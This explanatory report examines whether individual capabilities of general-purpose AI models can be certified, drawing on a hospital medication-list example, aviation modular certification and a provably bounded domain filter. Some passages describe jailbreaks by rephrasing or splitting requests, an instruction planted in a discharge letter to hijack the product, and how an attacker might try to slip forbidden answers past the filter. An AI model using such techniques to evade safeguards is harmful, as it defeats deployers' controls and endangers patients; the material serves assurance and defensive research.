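# Certifying individual capabilities of general-purpose AI models

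## What a certificate for one capability would claim

Capability certification is the proposal that an independent body examine one thing an AI model does, such as translating contracts or reading medication lists, and vouch only for that. Engineers routinely treat physical parts this way. The buyer of a pressure valve, for example, asks for the valve's papers, not the whole refinery's. It is unclear whether this arrangement makes sense for AI models, because developers do not assemble them from parts that correspond to tasks.

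The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, rather than a single function such as ranking search results or playing chess. Such a system is built around a neural network, which consists of layers of small computing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During pre-training, the developer feeds the network a very large body of text, images or audio, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes. Further rounds of post-training make the model more useful and better behaved. The same weights that produce a sonnet also produce a tax calculation. Some designs route each word through only part of the network, but training rather than an engineer determines what each part does, and there is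 usually no part that a developer could label "tax". This sharing of internal structure between capabilities is called entanglement, and it means that changing one capability can alter another.

Fine-tuning changes a finished model's weights by training it further on a smaller dataset, such as a collection of radiology reports. A safeguard stops a model from using or revealing an ability without removing it. It may be a tendency to refuse that was trained into the weights, or a separate filter that blocks certain inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output the safeguards were meant to block. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, such attacks have become harder, but users can still sometimes succeed by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

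### A hospital and its discharge letters

Suppose a hospital group runs six hospitals. When a patient goes home, the ward sends the family doctor a discharge letter. Somewhere in the letter, often in loose prose, the ward states which drugs the patient should now take, which doses have changed and which drugs it has stopped. The group wants a general-purpose model to turn each letter into a structured list of this information. A software company, the integrator, will build the model into a product and be responsible for the result. The group will sign only if an independent body certifies that the model extracts medication lists correctly.

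"Correctly" must be defined before anyone can check it. A usable claim might be that this version of the model, with this fixed prompt, when given a typed English discharge letter from one of the six hospitals, lists every drug with its dose, frequency and status (new, changed, continued or stopped), and makes an error that a pharmacist would rate as dangerous in no more than one letter in 1,000. The claim's scope is the tasks, inputs, model version and operating conditions it specifies. A capability here means the ability to perform a particular type of task to a stated standard.

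Suppose the model now gets 490 of 500 test letters right. That 98% score measures its performance on a fixed set of letters. An assurance claim is about letters nobody has written yet, and it needs evidence and an argument that others can check. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call a system assured when there are good reasons to believe that it will show certain harmful behaviours very rarely or never, where "rarely" might mean once in a million demands. In the hospital's case, the argument would have to show that the 500 letters resemble the ones to come, that the pharmacists who marked them agreed with one another, and that the ten failures were harmless. For a certificate, an independent party must also formally find that the claim holds under the stated conditions.

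Some technical authors use "certificate" differently. *Controllable AI* (2026) uses it to mean a computed guarantee that holds for any mix of user prompts and comes with explicit conditions under which it can fail. Such a guarantee could serve as evidence for a certificate in the institutional sense, as could a large, well-designed test.

The number of letters needed depends on the error rate the test must rule out. If the true rate of dangerous errors is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent letters is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To exclude a rate of *p* or worse with 95% confidence, that chance has to fall to 5%, which takes roughly *n* = 3/*p* letters without a single dangerous error. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 letters, which a hospital group could collect. Ruling out one in a million takes about three million, each with a trustworthy answer key. This is partly why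 Bloomfield and Rushby hold that testing alone is not enough where the required confidence is very high. They hold that engineers must also understand how the system works inside, which they consider infeasible for current machine learning.

### Four claims under one name

The hospital's claim is that the model can do a task to a standard. People also use "certifying a capability" to mean certifying that a model cannot do something dangerous, will not do it, or stays within a domain. These claims need different evidence, and different findings would refute them.

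A claim that a model "can" do a task is a claim about its error rate. A single bad letter refutes the claim only if the standard is zero errors. Otherwise, refuting it takes a representative sample with too many dangerous errors. Each good letter adds some evidence for the claim.

A "cannot" claim might be that the same model is unable to help a novice make a nerve agent. One success, by anyone using any method the claim allows for, refutes it. Failed attempts are weak support, since the tester may not have tried hard enough. Evaluators therefore put weight on elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do by prompting, tools or fine-tuning. *Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the usual structure of the argument. A red team, a group playing the attacker, identifies ways in which a user or the model itself could cause the harm. It then designs proxy tasks such that a model that fails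 them could not carry out those strategies. The developer fine-tunes the model to do the proxy tasks as well as possible, and the model still fails. The argument holds only if fine-tuning reliably brings out the ability and the red team is about as inventive as real attackers. The second assumption looks shakier, because real attackers are not available for comparison.

Under a "will not" claim, the model has the ability but safeguards prevent its use. A working jailbreak refutes the claim, as does any event that leaves the model without its safeguards. The sample wording in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) therefore includes the conditions that nobody will steal the weights or modify the system to unlock the capability. These conditions concern the company's security as much as the model. The paper also gives a sample "not capable" claim, which is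 supposed to hold however anyone modifies the system, but supports it with refusal training. In the terms used here, that is a mistake, because refusal training is a safeguard and evidence of refusal supports a "will not" claim.

A model that cannot do a task and one that will not may give the same useless answer in a test, so the two are easy to confuse. Telling them apart requires an attempt to remove the safeguard. The distinction matters more as models improve. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety arguments would rest on inability, and that developers would lose that option once their systems crossed dangerous thresholds. Some of this has already happened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recounts that in 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological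 or chemical weapons.

A "stays within" claim rules out everything outside a boundary. For the hospital, the claim would be that the product extracts medication lists and does nothing else. Any input a user could supply that makes the product do something else refutes the claim. For instance, a letter might contain a sentence, planted or accidental, that the model treats as an instruction to draft an email. An unclear boundary also weakens the claim. If the model remarks that a dose looks high, some pharmacists would call that part of the job and others unlicensed advice.

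A certificate for the "can" claim would not cover the other three claims. A hospital manager who reads "certified for medication lists" on a brochure may well think the certificate guarantees that the product does only that.

### What could go wrong

Within the scope, the most obvious failure is omission. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* gives an example from a related task, writing discharge instructions for patients. The physician's text listed changes to six drugs, including two blood thinners. One fine-tuned model produced instructions with no medication content at all. A second, trained with more detailed instructions, included the new drug metoprolol and both blood thinners but left out the explicit instruction to stop atenolol, which metoprolol was replacing. A patient who kept taking both would be on two drugs of the same class.

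Omissions are also hard to count. In *Extracting and Classifying Drug Discontinuations From Estonian Electronic Health Records*, a medical expert checked 100 extracted phrases for each of two drug groups and found 93% correct for diabetes drugs and 98% for statins. To estimate what the model had missed, reviewers read 100 more documents per group in which it had found no reason for stopping a drug. They found few misses on a relaxed criterion, so the estimated shares of reasons the model had found came with confidence intervals too wide to be much use to a buyer: 91% for diabetes drugs (65% to 100%) and 82% for statins (57% to 97%).

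Other errors occur in correctly formatted output. *Integrating Medication Leaflets Utilizing FHIR and an LLM-Based Question-Answer Pipeline*, a study of extraction from drug leaflets, found no format errors in the fields with a prescribed format, but it did find wrong groupings, missing items, invented statements, and cases where the leaflet did not make clear which dose belonged to which product. Those last cases have no correct answer to score against, and discharge letters will contain some like them. Performance may also differ by site because clinics keep records differently, so *Customizing Open Source LLMs for Quantitative Medication Attribute Extraction* (2025) scored its models clinic by clinic. It also separated coverage (the share of records for which the model returned usable output that matched a record) from accuracy on the records the model covered. A certificate that gave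 only accuracy would leave out the letters the model failed to process.

The list of situations outside the certificate's scope is open-ended. Someone might scan a handwritten letter or paste in one from a hospital abroad. A nurse might type a question about drug interactions into the same box and get a fluent answer. A staff member with a login might try to extract something dangerous from the model. The developer might replace the model with a newer version under the same name. Or the model's drug list might be perfect, but the pharmacy software that receives it has no field for stopped drugs. Bloomfield and Rushby call this last kind a system failure, in which every component meets its requirements and the harm comes from how the components interact.

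What a certificate claims depends on the object it describes. A certificate for the model would have to cover whatever anyone might do with its weights, while one for a capability covers a single task under stated conditions. A certificate for the deployed system covers the product in use, including its prompt, its filters, its checks and the people who act on the output. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, leans towards the deployed system in an August 2026 discussion paper. The agency is considering evaluating the final user-facing device rather than the underlying model on its own, according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

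Certifying the system can also reduce how much evidence is needed about the model. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend surrounding AI components with simpler guards that engineers can assure by conventional means. In the hospital, an ordinary program could compare the list with the letter and flag any drug name that appears in only one of them. It would be much harder for the program to detect a drug that is marked as continued in the list but stopped in the letter.

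### Why certify narrowly, and why the idea worries people

Cost is the most practical reason. Few hospitals can test a frontier model themselves. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that buyers spend less on their own checks when they can rely on shared independent assessments. They expect the saving to matter most for organisations with little in-house expertise. Reusing an assessment would spread the cost further. If one body had already examined the model's reading of medication lists, a second hospital group would need to check only how its own letters and software differ. The FDA paper explores a related idea, a master file that could let a model's developer take part in device reviews without being the sponsor of a device, as Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains.

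A tester can also sample a narrow scope. The FDA paper, as Eglovitch quotes it, acknowledges that for generative devices the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical". But a tester can draw a sample of 3,000 discharge letters from six hospitals. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a programme based on this reasoning. It would start with the pieces that are easiest to assure, such as small guardrail models and formally structured code, and treat verifying unrestricted general-purpose behaviour as a "grand challenge" that need not delay the other work. The proposal depends on being able to establish a system's safety from its pieces.

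Broad scores are a poor substitute for a certificate for one capability, because capabilities are uneven. *Hallucinations and Key Information Extraction in Medical Texts* (2025) tested open-source models on summaries of hospital discharge reports. The best result for capturing the reasons for admission was 83%, while the lowest for follow-up arrangements was 29%. Those models are old now, but a gap that large within one type of document is a reason to ask for evidence on each task.

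The ability to read medication lists may not have clear boundaries the way a valve does, because it shares weights with the model's other abilities. Reading such a list draws on vocabulary, arithmetic, medical knowledge and instruction-following, all of which the model uses elsewhere. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, makes the same point about a standard benchmark, where a single question may require factual recall, command of language and several forms of reasoning. If a developer fine-tunes the model to write better marketing copy, nothing in its construction guarantees that it will read dosages as it did before. Aviation authorities give credit to individual software parts only after seeing evidence that faults in one part cannot disturb another. Experiments are needed to determine how much changing one of a model's abilities affects the others.

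Two desirable skills can also create a risk when combined. If a model reads letters accurately and follows instructions faithfully, someone could take over the product by putting an instruction in a letter. An examiner who tested the two skills separately could pass the model on both without finding this risk. Brundage and colleagues call the general mistake an abstraction error, which means treating a partial unit of analysis, such as a component in isolation, as if it were enough to judge the whole.

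A further difficulty is that some capabilities arise unexpectedly during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes them as hard to predict even with full information about the training set-up. A model may therefore reach the hospital with abilities that nobody thought to exclude, and the next version may bring others. Brundage and colleagues propose that certificates stay valid only while their underlying assumptions hold, with an automatic downgrade or review after a material change. The hospital would have to learn from the developer that the weights had changed, and someone would then have to decide whether a change made for other customers was material to reading medication lists.

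## How aviation certifies software parts, and what it demands first

In 2001, aviation regulators certified an aeroplane as a whole and had no procedure for certifying a piece of its software separately. Rushby (2001) explained this in *Modular Certification*, a report for NASA on whether separate certification was possible. According to Rushby's later slides, *Beyond Integration*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies only aeroplanes, engines and propellers.

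The question had become pressing because aircraft makers were changing how they divided functions among computers. In the older "federated" layout, each function had its own computer, so the autopilot ran on one and flight management on another. Rushby (1999), in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, explains that this layout also kept a fault in the computer where it occurred, because the computers exchanged little beyond sensor and control data. But duplicate hardware was expensive, and separate systems could do little together. Makers therefore moved towards integrated modular avionics, in which several functions share one fault-tolerant computer. Sharing weakened the natural barriers between functions, which a general-purpose AI model never had.

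### The tyre and the fuel tank

The case for certifying parts was largely that it would cut costs. A supplier could make the safety argument for its component once, and each aircraft maker would add only an argument about integration. The idea also looked feasible, because engineers already built aircraft from components with defined interfaces and informally reused arguments from one aircraft to the next. Rushby objects that engineers define interfaces for normal operation, whereas much of certification concerns what happens when something breaks.

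Rushby's example is Concorde's tyres. In normal operation a tyre interacts with the rest of the aircraft mechanically, through the wheels, and thermally, because it is still hot when the undercarriage retracts after take-off. An engineer can use these interfaces to work out what a tyre needs, such as strength, durability and the ability to disperse water. The crash near Paris in July 2000 revealed another interaction. Pieces of a disintegrating tyre can break open the fuel tanks in the wing, although no designed interface connects a tyre to a tank. An inspector could not have found this hazard by examining the tyre alone, because it depends on where the tanks are. Rushby concludes that modular certification in its most general form is infeasible.

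He then identifies a narrower version that could work for several pieces of software in a known aircraft. Examiners assess each piece in the context of that aircraft and rely only on assumptions about the other pieces. They still can't certify the software for a function separately from the function itself, because nobody can judge control software without knowing what it controls. For the hospital group, the equivalent would be a certificate for reading medication lists within a particular product. The examiner might not have to study the model's other abilities, but would still have to study the product and the hospitals.

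### Engine controller and thrust reverser

Rushby's example has two programs, one that controls an engine and one that controls the thrust reverser, which redirects the engine's thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. The programs interact, so an examiner cannot assess either without knowing something about the other. Assume-guarantee reasoning limits how much the examiner has to know. Engineers prove a property of the reverser's software from stated assumptions about the engine controller, then prove that the controller satisfies those assumptions. They do the same in the other direction.

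Engineers show that program A delivers property P if its surroundings ensure Q, and that program B delivers Q if its surroundings ensure P. Logic alone does not let them conclude that A and B together deliver both properties, because "if Q then P" and "if P then Q" are both true when P and Q are both false. Both proofs could therefore be correct even if both programs failed. A common remedy is to reason in time steps, so that each program's behaviour at one step depends only on what the other did at earlier steps. Rushby cites a rule for this kind of circular argument by the computer scientist K. L. McMillan, and used a proof-checking program to confirm that the rule is sound.

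Computer scientists use the method to verify that programs work correctly, but a certifier must also know that a component cannot go badly wrong when other things go wrong. Rushby therefore separates normal guarantees from abnormal ones. Normally, the engine controller may supply the reverser with sensor data. The data could stop or become corrupt, so the reverser's software has to check that they are recent and sound, and do something safe if they are not. Its engineers write this down as a second, weaker guarantee for when the normal assumption fails. At the extreme, they could assume nothing about the controller and allow for any behaviour, including behaviour that looks malicious. But many functions need some minimum assumption. The reverser may depend on the controller not losing control of the engine, which a regulator would demand of the controller anyway.

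All this assumes that a failed controller can affect the reverser only through the data it passes. But a failed program might also overwrite the reverser's private variables or use up the processor time the reverser needs. Nothing written into the failed program can reliably prevent this, so the protection, which engineers call partitioning, has to come from outside both programs. On a shared computer, the "bus", the communication system that connects the functions, provides most of this protection. Certifiers must examine the bus itself against a stated list of the kinds and numbers of faults it can withstand. With partitioning in place, a faulty component can harm a sound one only by supplying bad data or performing its own function badly, and assumptions and guarantees can cover both.

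Engineers cannot trust a failed controller to leave its neighbour's memory alone, but Rushby argues that they can still trust it to keep a weak guarantee because it is made of several parts. When its software fails, a mechanical backup may still control the engine, or at least shut it down safely. This works only if the failing software cannot disable the backup, so engineers need partitioning inside a function as well as between functions.

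They then have to prove three properties. Safe function means that the component does its own job safely under every combination of internal and external faults its specification allows for. For example, the engine controller has to control the engine safely even if one of its sensors has failed. True guarantees means that, under the same faults, the component still delivers at least one of the normal or abnormal guarantees that its neighbours rely on.

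The remaining property, controlled failure, rules out a domino effect. Suppose a fault reduces the controller's normal guarantee, G, to a weaker one, G′. The reverser may then have to fall back to a weaker guarantee as well, but this must not push the controller down to a still weaker guarantee, G″, and so on. To prove that it cannot, engineers rank faults and guarantees by severity, with normal guarantees at level 0. If a component has internal faults at level *i*, and all its neighbours deliver guarantees at level *i* or better, it must also deliver one at level *i* or better.

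Certified equipment can fall short of this. Rushby's slides describe an Airbus A340 flight from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two engines shut down, and the crew found they were critically low on fuel and landed in Amsterdam. Two computers managed the fuel, and the healthier one was supposed to send the commands. Both had faults, and the system ranked the one that could no longer send anything as the healthier. Further backups stayed idle because the computers' signals indicated that at least one still worked. In the terms of the 2001 report, none of the pair's guarantees still held, and the neighbouring systems could not detect this.

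Designs that look sensible can also make failures spread. To avoid losing data, a designer might have the engine controller wait for the reverser to acknowledge each message. If the reverser has failed, the acknowledgement never comes and the controller stalls too. Rushby advises that no component should control another's progress. He adds that his approach is practical only where components do not depend on one another in strong or complex ways, a condition that is hard to meet when a model's abilities are entangled.

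### What the FAA gives credit for

Three years later the FAA issued a procedure for reusing software across projects and companies. Its advisory circular AC 20-148, *Reusable Software Components* (2004), applies to software that several aircraft systems might use, such as an operating system, a library or a communication protocol. Following the circular is optional. It describes one acceptable way to show compliance, and the agency may accept others.

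The procedure builds on DO-178B, a 1992 industry standard that sets objectives for developing and testing airborne software. More objectives apply where a failure would be more dangerous. For each objective, the component's developer records in a table which of three grades of credit they are seeking, the assumptions behind it, the evidence, and the work that remains for others.

| Credit for an objective | When it applies | What the integrator still has to do |
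|---|---|---|
| Full | The developer's data satisfy the objective completely, and all the associated assumptions hold | Confirm the assumptions |
| Partial | The data satisfy part of the objective | Complete the rest, which the developer must describe |
| None | The data do not satisfy the objective | Satisfy the whole objective |

If the integrator has to do anything more to meet an objective, the credit for it is partial at best, even when the developer has spelled out exactly what to do. The developer's assumptions must also hold. The developer might assume that the source code, the type of compiler and the compiler's settings will stay the same. An integrator who changes the compiler gets no credit for the objectives that depended on it.

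The integrator still has to do much of the work. The FAA warns that a reusable component is unlikely to satisfy all the objectives, and lists tasks its developer typically cannot complete, such as testing on the real hardware, analyzing timing and memory, and checking the partitioning. The developer does not know what else will run on the same computer. A company that sold a model "precertified" for medication lists would similarly not know the hospital's letters or its pharmacy software.

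One task on the list, coupling analysis, bears directly on entanglement. The integrator works out how components depend on one another's data (data coupling) and how they influence one another's execution (control coupling). The integrator must then identify every possible side effect of a change to data and show that none of them harms function or performance. The FAA's rule of thumb is that a component's data should change only at defined interfaces, where the component fully controls what happens. Engineers can trace these effects in ordinary software because variables have names and the code that changes them can be read. A model's weights lack such labels, and a single round of fine-tuning can change all of them.

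Developers must also plan for deactivated code, such as functions in a reusable component that its first customer needed but later customers do not, for instance by explaining in the user's guide how to turn a function off. Both developer and integrator must record which code is inactive and what keeps it inactive, and ask how they can be sure that nobody will switch it on by accident in the new system. For the hospital, nearly everything a general-purpose model can do is unused function like this. The comparison is limited because a model's developer usually cannot identify the location of, or the switch for, an ability such as writing marketing copy, as they could with deactivated code.

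The FAA writes the developer an acceptance letter only after it has approved a product that contains the component. The letter must state prominently that acceptance in one project is not approval in any other. A later user may rely on the letter without a fresh review of the component's data if the component is unchanged, the use stays within the letter's limitations and no new concerns arise about safety, installation, operation, function or performance. That user must also examine how the component has performed in service. To help users do this, the developer keeps a list of everyone who uses the component and shares problem reports with them.

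Any change to the component ends the acceptance granted in the letter, and the parties have to analyse the effects of the change and seek acceptance again as part of a project. By contrast, under Brundage and colleagues' proposal for AI certificates, only a material change would trigger a downgrade or review. Under the circular, the size of a change affects only how much work is needed to regain acceptance. Its examples of changes that could have adverse effects include spare memory falling below 5% and changes in coupling so extensive that engineers must redo more than half of the coverage analysis. The component may also lose its reusable status everywhere if a regulator issues an airworthiness directive (an order to correct an unsafe condition) for any system that contains it.

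The FAA's record still lists the circular as active, although its text refers to the 1992 edition of the software standard. The FAA's list of guidance documents, *Software & Airborne Electronic Hardware*, also includes the more recent AC 20-170, which covers integrated modular avionics and draws on an industry document called DO-297.

### Safety arguments in modules

Credit for an objective shows that a developer did certain work, but it does not by itself explain why the aircraft is safe. A safety case explains this through an explicit argument that links safety requirements to evidence. Kelly (2001), in *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, proposed dividing such arguments into modules that match the system's modules, so that engineers could replace one part without re-examining the whole case.

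Each module of the argument needs an interface, just as a software module does. The interface must list the claims the module supports, the evidence it uses, the context it assumes, and the other modules it relies on. Context is easy to overlook. If one module assumes an operating temperature of 10 to 20 °C and another assumes 20 to 30 °C, each argument could be sound, but the combination would be inconsistent. In the hospital's case, one examiner might have tested the model only on typed letters, while another assumed that the product could accept scans.

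Kelly adds a module about interactions because he does not expect the separate arguments to make a complete case. Combined parts can behave in ways that none of them shows alone. An appendix by C. H. Pygott gives examples. A program that starts quickly might report a slower one as failed because the slower one has not yet sent anything. An application that supplies data to the engine manager might shut down early and leave the engine to run up uncontrollably. Kelly notes that how far engineers can reason about modules independently depends heavily on how much partitioning they can assure in the real system. Pygott considers partitioning by resource. An application needs memory, communications and time, and another application can interfere by corrupting something directly or by using too much of a resource.

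Engineers outside aviation have adopted a similar structure. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025) describes work on an autonomous ferry at DNV, a Norwegian assurance company. McGeorge and Glomsrud first tried to write a single safety argument for the ferry's navigation, but it needed too many steps with too many dependencies, and the several companies responsible did not necessarily want to show one another every detail. They then wrote contracts for the parts. For example, the situational-awareness system guarantees data on the predicted state of obstacles, and the motion planner assumes it will receive this data.

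An examiner can therefore ask two separate questions. Could a part's guarantee fail even though all its assumptions are true? And could a part keep its guarantee while another part's assumption that depends on it is false? The second can happen if the awareness system supplies good data on the obstacles it has detected, but the planner needs data on all obstacles. A hospital could have the same problem if a model correctly listed every drug in the letter and the pharmacy software treated that list as everything the patient takes.

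In one respect, computer security certification comes closer than aviation certification to what the hospital wants. Rushby notes that civil aviation certifies a system's properties and judges its fitness for a purpose in a single decision. In computer security, an evaluator can certify that a product has certain properties and leave someone else to decide whether they are enough. A certificate for one capability could work this way, but it would still need what Rushby calls composability, meaning that a component keeps its properties inside a larger system. To infer the larger system's safety from its parts, an examiner also needs compositionality, meaning that the system's properties follow from those of its components.

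### How the rules treat learned components

All of these methods rely on people having designed the software. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* acknowledges that the usual techniques assume a designer can explain every aspect of the design, which does not readily extend to AI. Whoever develops the AI is still responsible for its performance and must be able to show that it is acceptable. The agency plans to start with lower-risk uses and adapt its methods with experience. It also distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed once in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in operation and needs separate methods.

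A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, is writing guidelines that would fill the gap. In a presentation on the draft, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee says the difficulty is traceability. Engineers can trace conventional source code back to the functions the aircraft needs, but they can't directly trace the low-level design that a training process produces. This also affects handling deactivated code and analyzing coupling, since both depend on knowing which part of the software does what.

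The committee's answer is a new unit, the machine learning constituent, which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need to run. Assessors treat it as a single entity. This is workable for a model that does one thing, such as recognising a runway in camera images. For a general-purpose model, the unit includes the whole model and all its abilities.

The first issue of the guidelines would also exclude most general-purpose models. It covers only models that do not adapt in service and that developers train by supervised learning, which uses examples with known answers. A general-purpose model with frozen weights would meet the first condition, but its developers usually train it to predict text and then, in part, by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights according to rewards for the model's outputs. SAE International and EUROCAE have left reinforcement learning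 to a second issue. The draft also goes no higher than design assurance level C. Developers cannot use it if a hazard assessment calls for level B or level A, which is the most demanding level and applies to software whose failure could be catastrophic.

In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish in June 2026 and still had about 1,800 comments from one ballot to address. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A report on reinforcement learning is to follow by June 2027.

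The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has considered a wider range of AI systems. Its first regulatory proposal on AI, from November 2025, covers systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. It includes both supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). The agency planned a second proposal for 2026, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025). In the meantime, EASA (2026) has consulted on technical guidance that adds reinforcement learning and operations that don't require a human user to be present.

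Even this wider framework does not treat a model's abilities as separable parts. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that a system performs its intended function safely within a declared operational domain, which resembles a scoped claim about one capability. But it adds that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". An examiner of the hospital's model would therefore need to know about training that had nothing to do with medication. The paper mentions large language models only as an emerging technology for discussion at an event that month.

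According to EASA, a tool that an organisation uses in its work may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. By the same reasoning, the hospital would have little need for a certificate if a pharmacist checked every medication list against the letter, but the checking would take up much of the time that the model was supposed to save.

### Contracts around a general model

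A more ambitious route is to apply assume-guarantee reasoning to the model as a component. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes this for vehicles and robots that contain foundation models (large general-purpose models). Engineers would write a contract that states the conditions under which the model should work and the properties its output should have. Because the same input can produce different outputs, the contract may set probabilities instead of absolute guarantees. When the conditions are not met or uncertainty is too high, the component should report "unknown" so that other parts do not rely on a guess. A monitor checks the system in operation and switches to a simpler, verified controller if something goes wrong.

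For the hospital, a contract might assume a typed English letter below a certain length. It might guarantee a list in a fixed format in which every entry quotes the sentence it came from, with unclear doses marked as unknown. An ordinary program could check the format and the quotations, and pass doubtful letters to a pharmacist. This is close to Rushby's abnormal guarantee, with the pharmacist in the role of the mechanical backup. These checks would still miss some errors, such as a stopped drug marked as continued. According to the proposal, an error can satisfy the format of an interface and still invalidate the reasoning that follows.

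The hospital can also use a limited form of partitioning. An engineer can run the model in its own process, limit its memory and time, and deny it access to the pharmacy's database. These conventional measures protect other software from the model, but they don't protect one of the model's abilities from another.

That limit matters when the developer releases an update. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, engineers may not need to verify the whole system again if they can show that the new component meets the same contracts. In a well-partitioned aircraft, changing the engine controller gives no reason to retest the reverser's internal calculations. With a model, someone would have to show again that the updated version reads medication lists to the agreed standard. Doing that by testing alone would take another 3,000 or so letters. The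 hospital could safely test less only if it had evidence that the update had not affected this ability.

The table below compares aviation's conditions with what a general-purpose model offers without outside guards and without training methods meant to keep capabilities separate.

| Condition | What aviation asks for | What a general-purpose model offers by default |
|---|---|---|
| Partitioning | A mechanism outside the components that stops a fault in one from disturbing another | Nothing between capabilities, which share weights; ordinary computing can isolate the model as a whole |
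| Assume-guarantee reasoning | Written assumptions about other components, each with its own proof | No internal components that match tasks; engineers can write a contract for the whole model |
| Normal and abnormal guarantees | A defined, weaker behaviour for when inputs or neighbours fail | Often a fluent answer to an input outside the scope, with no dependable signal that something is wrong |
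| Safe function and true guarantees | Proof for every combination of faults that the specification allows | Test results on samples, and no agreed list of internal faults |
| Controlled failure | Ranked guarantees that stop one failure from setting off another | No ranking, and no known limit on how far a change or fault spreads between capabilities |
| Coupling analysis | Every side effect of a change to data identified and shown to be harmless | Nameless weights, so engineers must look for side effects by experiment |
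| Deactivated code | A record of unused functions and of the mechanism that keeps them off | No complete list of abilities and no separate switch for each; refusal training discourages some uses |
| Traceability | Code that engineers can trace to the function it serves | Weights that training has set, with no direct link to a function |
| Unchanged component | Acceptance that ends with any modification | One version with fixed weights can meet this; a service that the developer updates cannot |

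## Guarantees computed for one domain or one task

A general-purpose model has no internal partitions between its abilities, but engineers can still compute guarantees about its output. They can put a filter around the model and prove a limit on the probability that an off-topic answer gets through, whatever the user types. They can also run the model on a random sample of inputs and use the number of failures to calculate how high the true failure rate could be. Researchers call both results certificates. For the hospital, a filter would support the claim that the product "stays within" medication lists, and sampling would support the claim that it "can" read them.

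### A filter that holds for every prompt

In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) consider a health chatbot that a user tries to persuade to help with tax fraud. Because jailbreaks can get around refusal training, they look for a limit that holds for every possible prompt, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

The method first divides all possible answers into three groups. The target domain contains the answers the product should give. The forbidden set contains off-topic answers that could do harm or that someone would have a reason to seek. The third group contains everything else, such as "The sky is blue" repeated three times, which the deployer doesn't need to guard against. The deployer might forbid even a harmless love poem, because users who wanted poems would add to its computing bill.

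An atomic certificate gives an upper bound on the probability that the model produces one exact answer, *y*, under any prompt. A domain certificate gives a single upper bound, ε, on the probability of each answer in the forbidden set under any prompt.

For an ordinary language model, the only value of ε that anyone knows how to prove is 1, which rules nothing out. Emde and colleagues' system, VALID, therefore pairs the general model, *L*, with a much smaller "guide" model, *G*. They train the guide from scratch on in-domain text alone, so it assigns reasonable probabilities to medical sentences and tiny ones to tax advice. The guide never receives the prompt, so no prompt can influence it. Both models generate text in tokens (words or fragments of words), and the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

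VALID handles a prompt *x* as follows:

1. The general model drafts an answer, *y*, which is *N* tokens long.
2. A program looks up how likely the general model was to write *y* after this prompt, and how likely the guide would be to write *y* with no prompt.
3. If the general model's probability is at most 2ᵏᴺ times the guide's, the user receives *y*. The deployer chooses *k*, and a smaller *k* makes the filter stricter.
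4. Otherwise the program discards *y* and asks for another draft. After *T* failed drafts it abstains.

The combined system, *M*, then obeys this limit:

*M*(*y*|*x*) ≤ 2ᵏᴺ · *T* · *G*(*y*)

For a given prompt, the proof has two cases. If the test rejects *y*, the user cannot receive it. If the test accepts *y*, the general model's chance of drafting it was at most 2ᵏᴺ · *G*(*y*), since that is the condition for acceptance. The user therefore receives *y* with at most this probability in any one round, and at most *T* times this probability over *T* rounds. The limit is the same for all prompts because it does not depend on the prompt.

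Here is an example with round numbers, adapted from an illustration in the paper. Suppose the general model gives each token in an answer a probability of 0.1, while the guide gives each token 0.05 if the answer is on topic and 0.01 if it is off topic. The general model's probability per token is then twice the guide's for the on-topic answer and ten times the guide's for the off-topic one. Setting *k* to 2 allows a ratio of up to four per token, so the on-topic answer passes and the off-topic one fails.

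An attacker could look for a different prompt under which the off-topic answer passes, but it passes only if the general model's probability of writing it under that prompt is at most 4¹⁰ × 0.01¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴. Allowing five drafts raises the limit to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. The same formula gives the on-topic answer a limit of about 10⁻⁷. The general model's probability of writing that exact answer was 10⁻¹⁰, well below the limit, so the limit does not block it.

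"Repeat after me" can easily make an ordinary model produce a sentence, but it makes the sentence so likely that the filter rejects it. To get past the filter, an attacker has to find a prompt that makes the forbidden answer less likely. A badly chosen *k* can still make the guarantee meaningless. With *k* at 7, the filter would allow a ratio of 128 per token, and the limit on the probability of the off-topic answer would rise above 1.

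### What the filter cost in three domains

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. The general models were versions of Google's Gemma 2 with two billion weights and Meta's Llama 3 with eight billion. The guides had between 34 million and 184 million weights, and training the medical one took about two hours on eight high-end chips. The models are small and old, but the proof does not depend on which general model is used with the filter.

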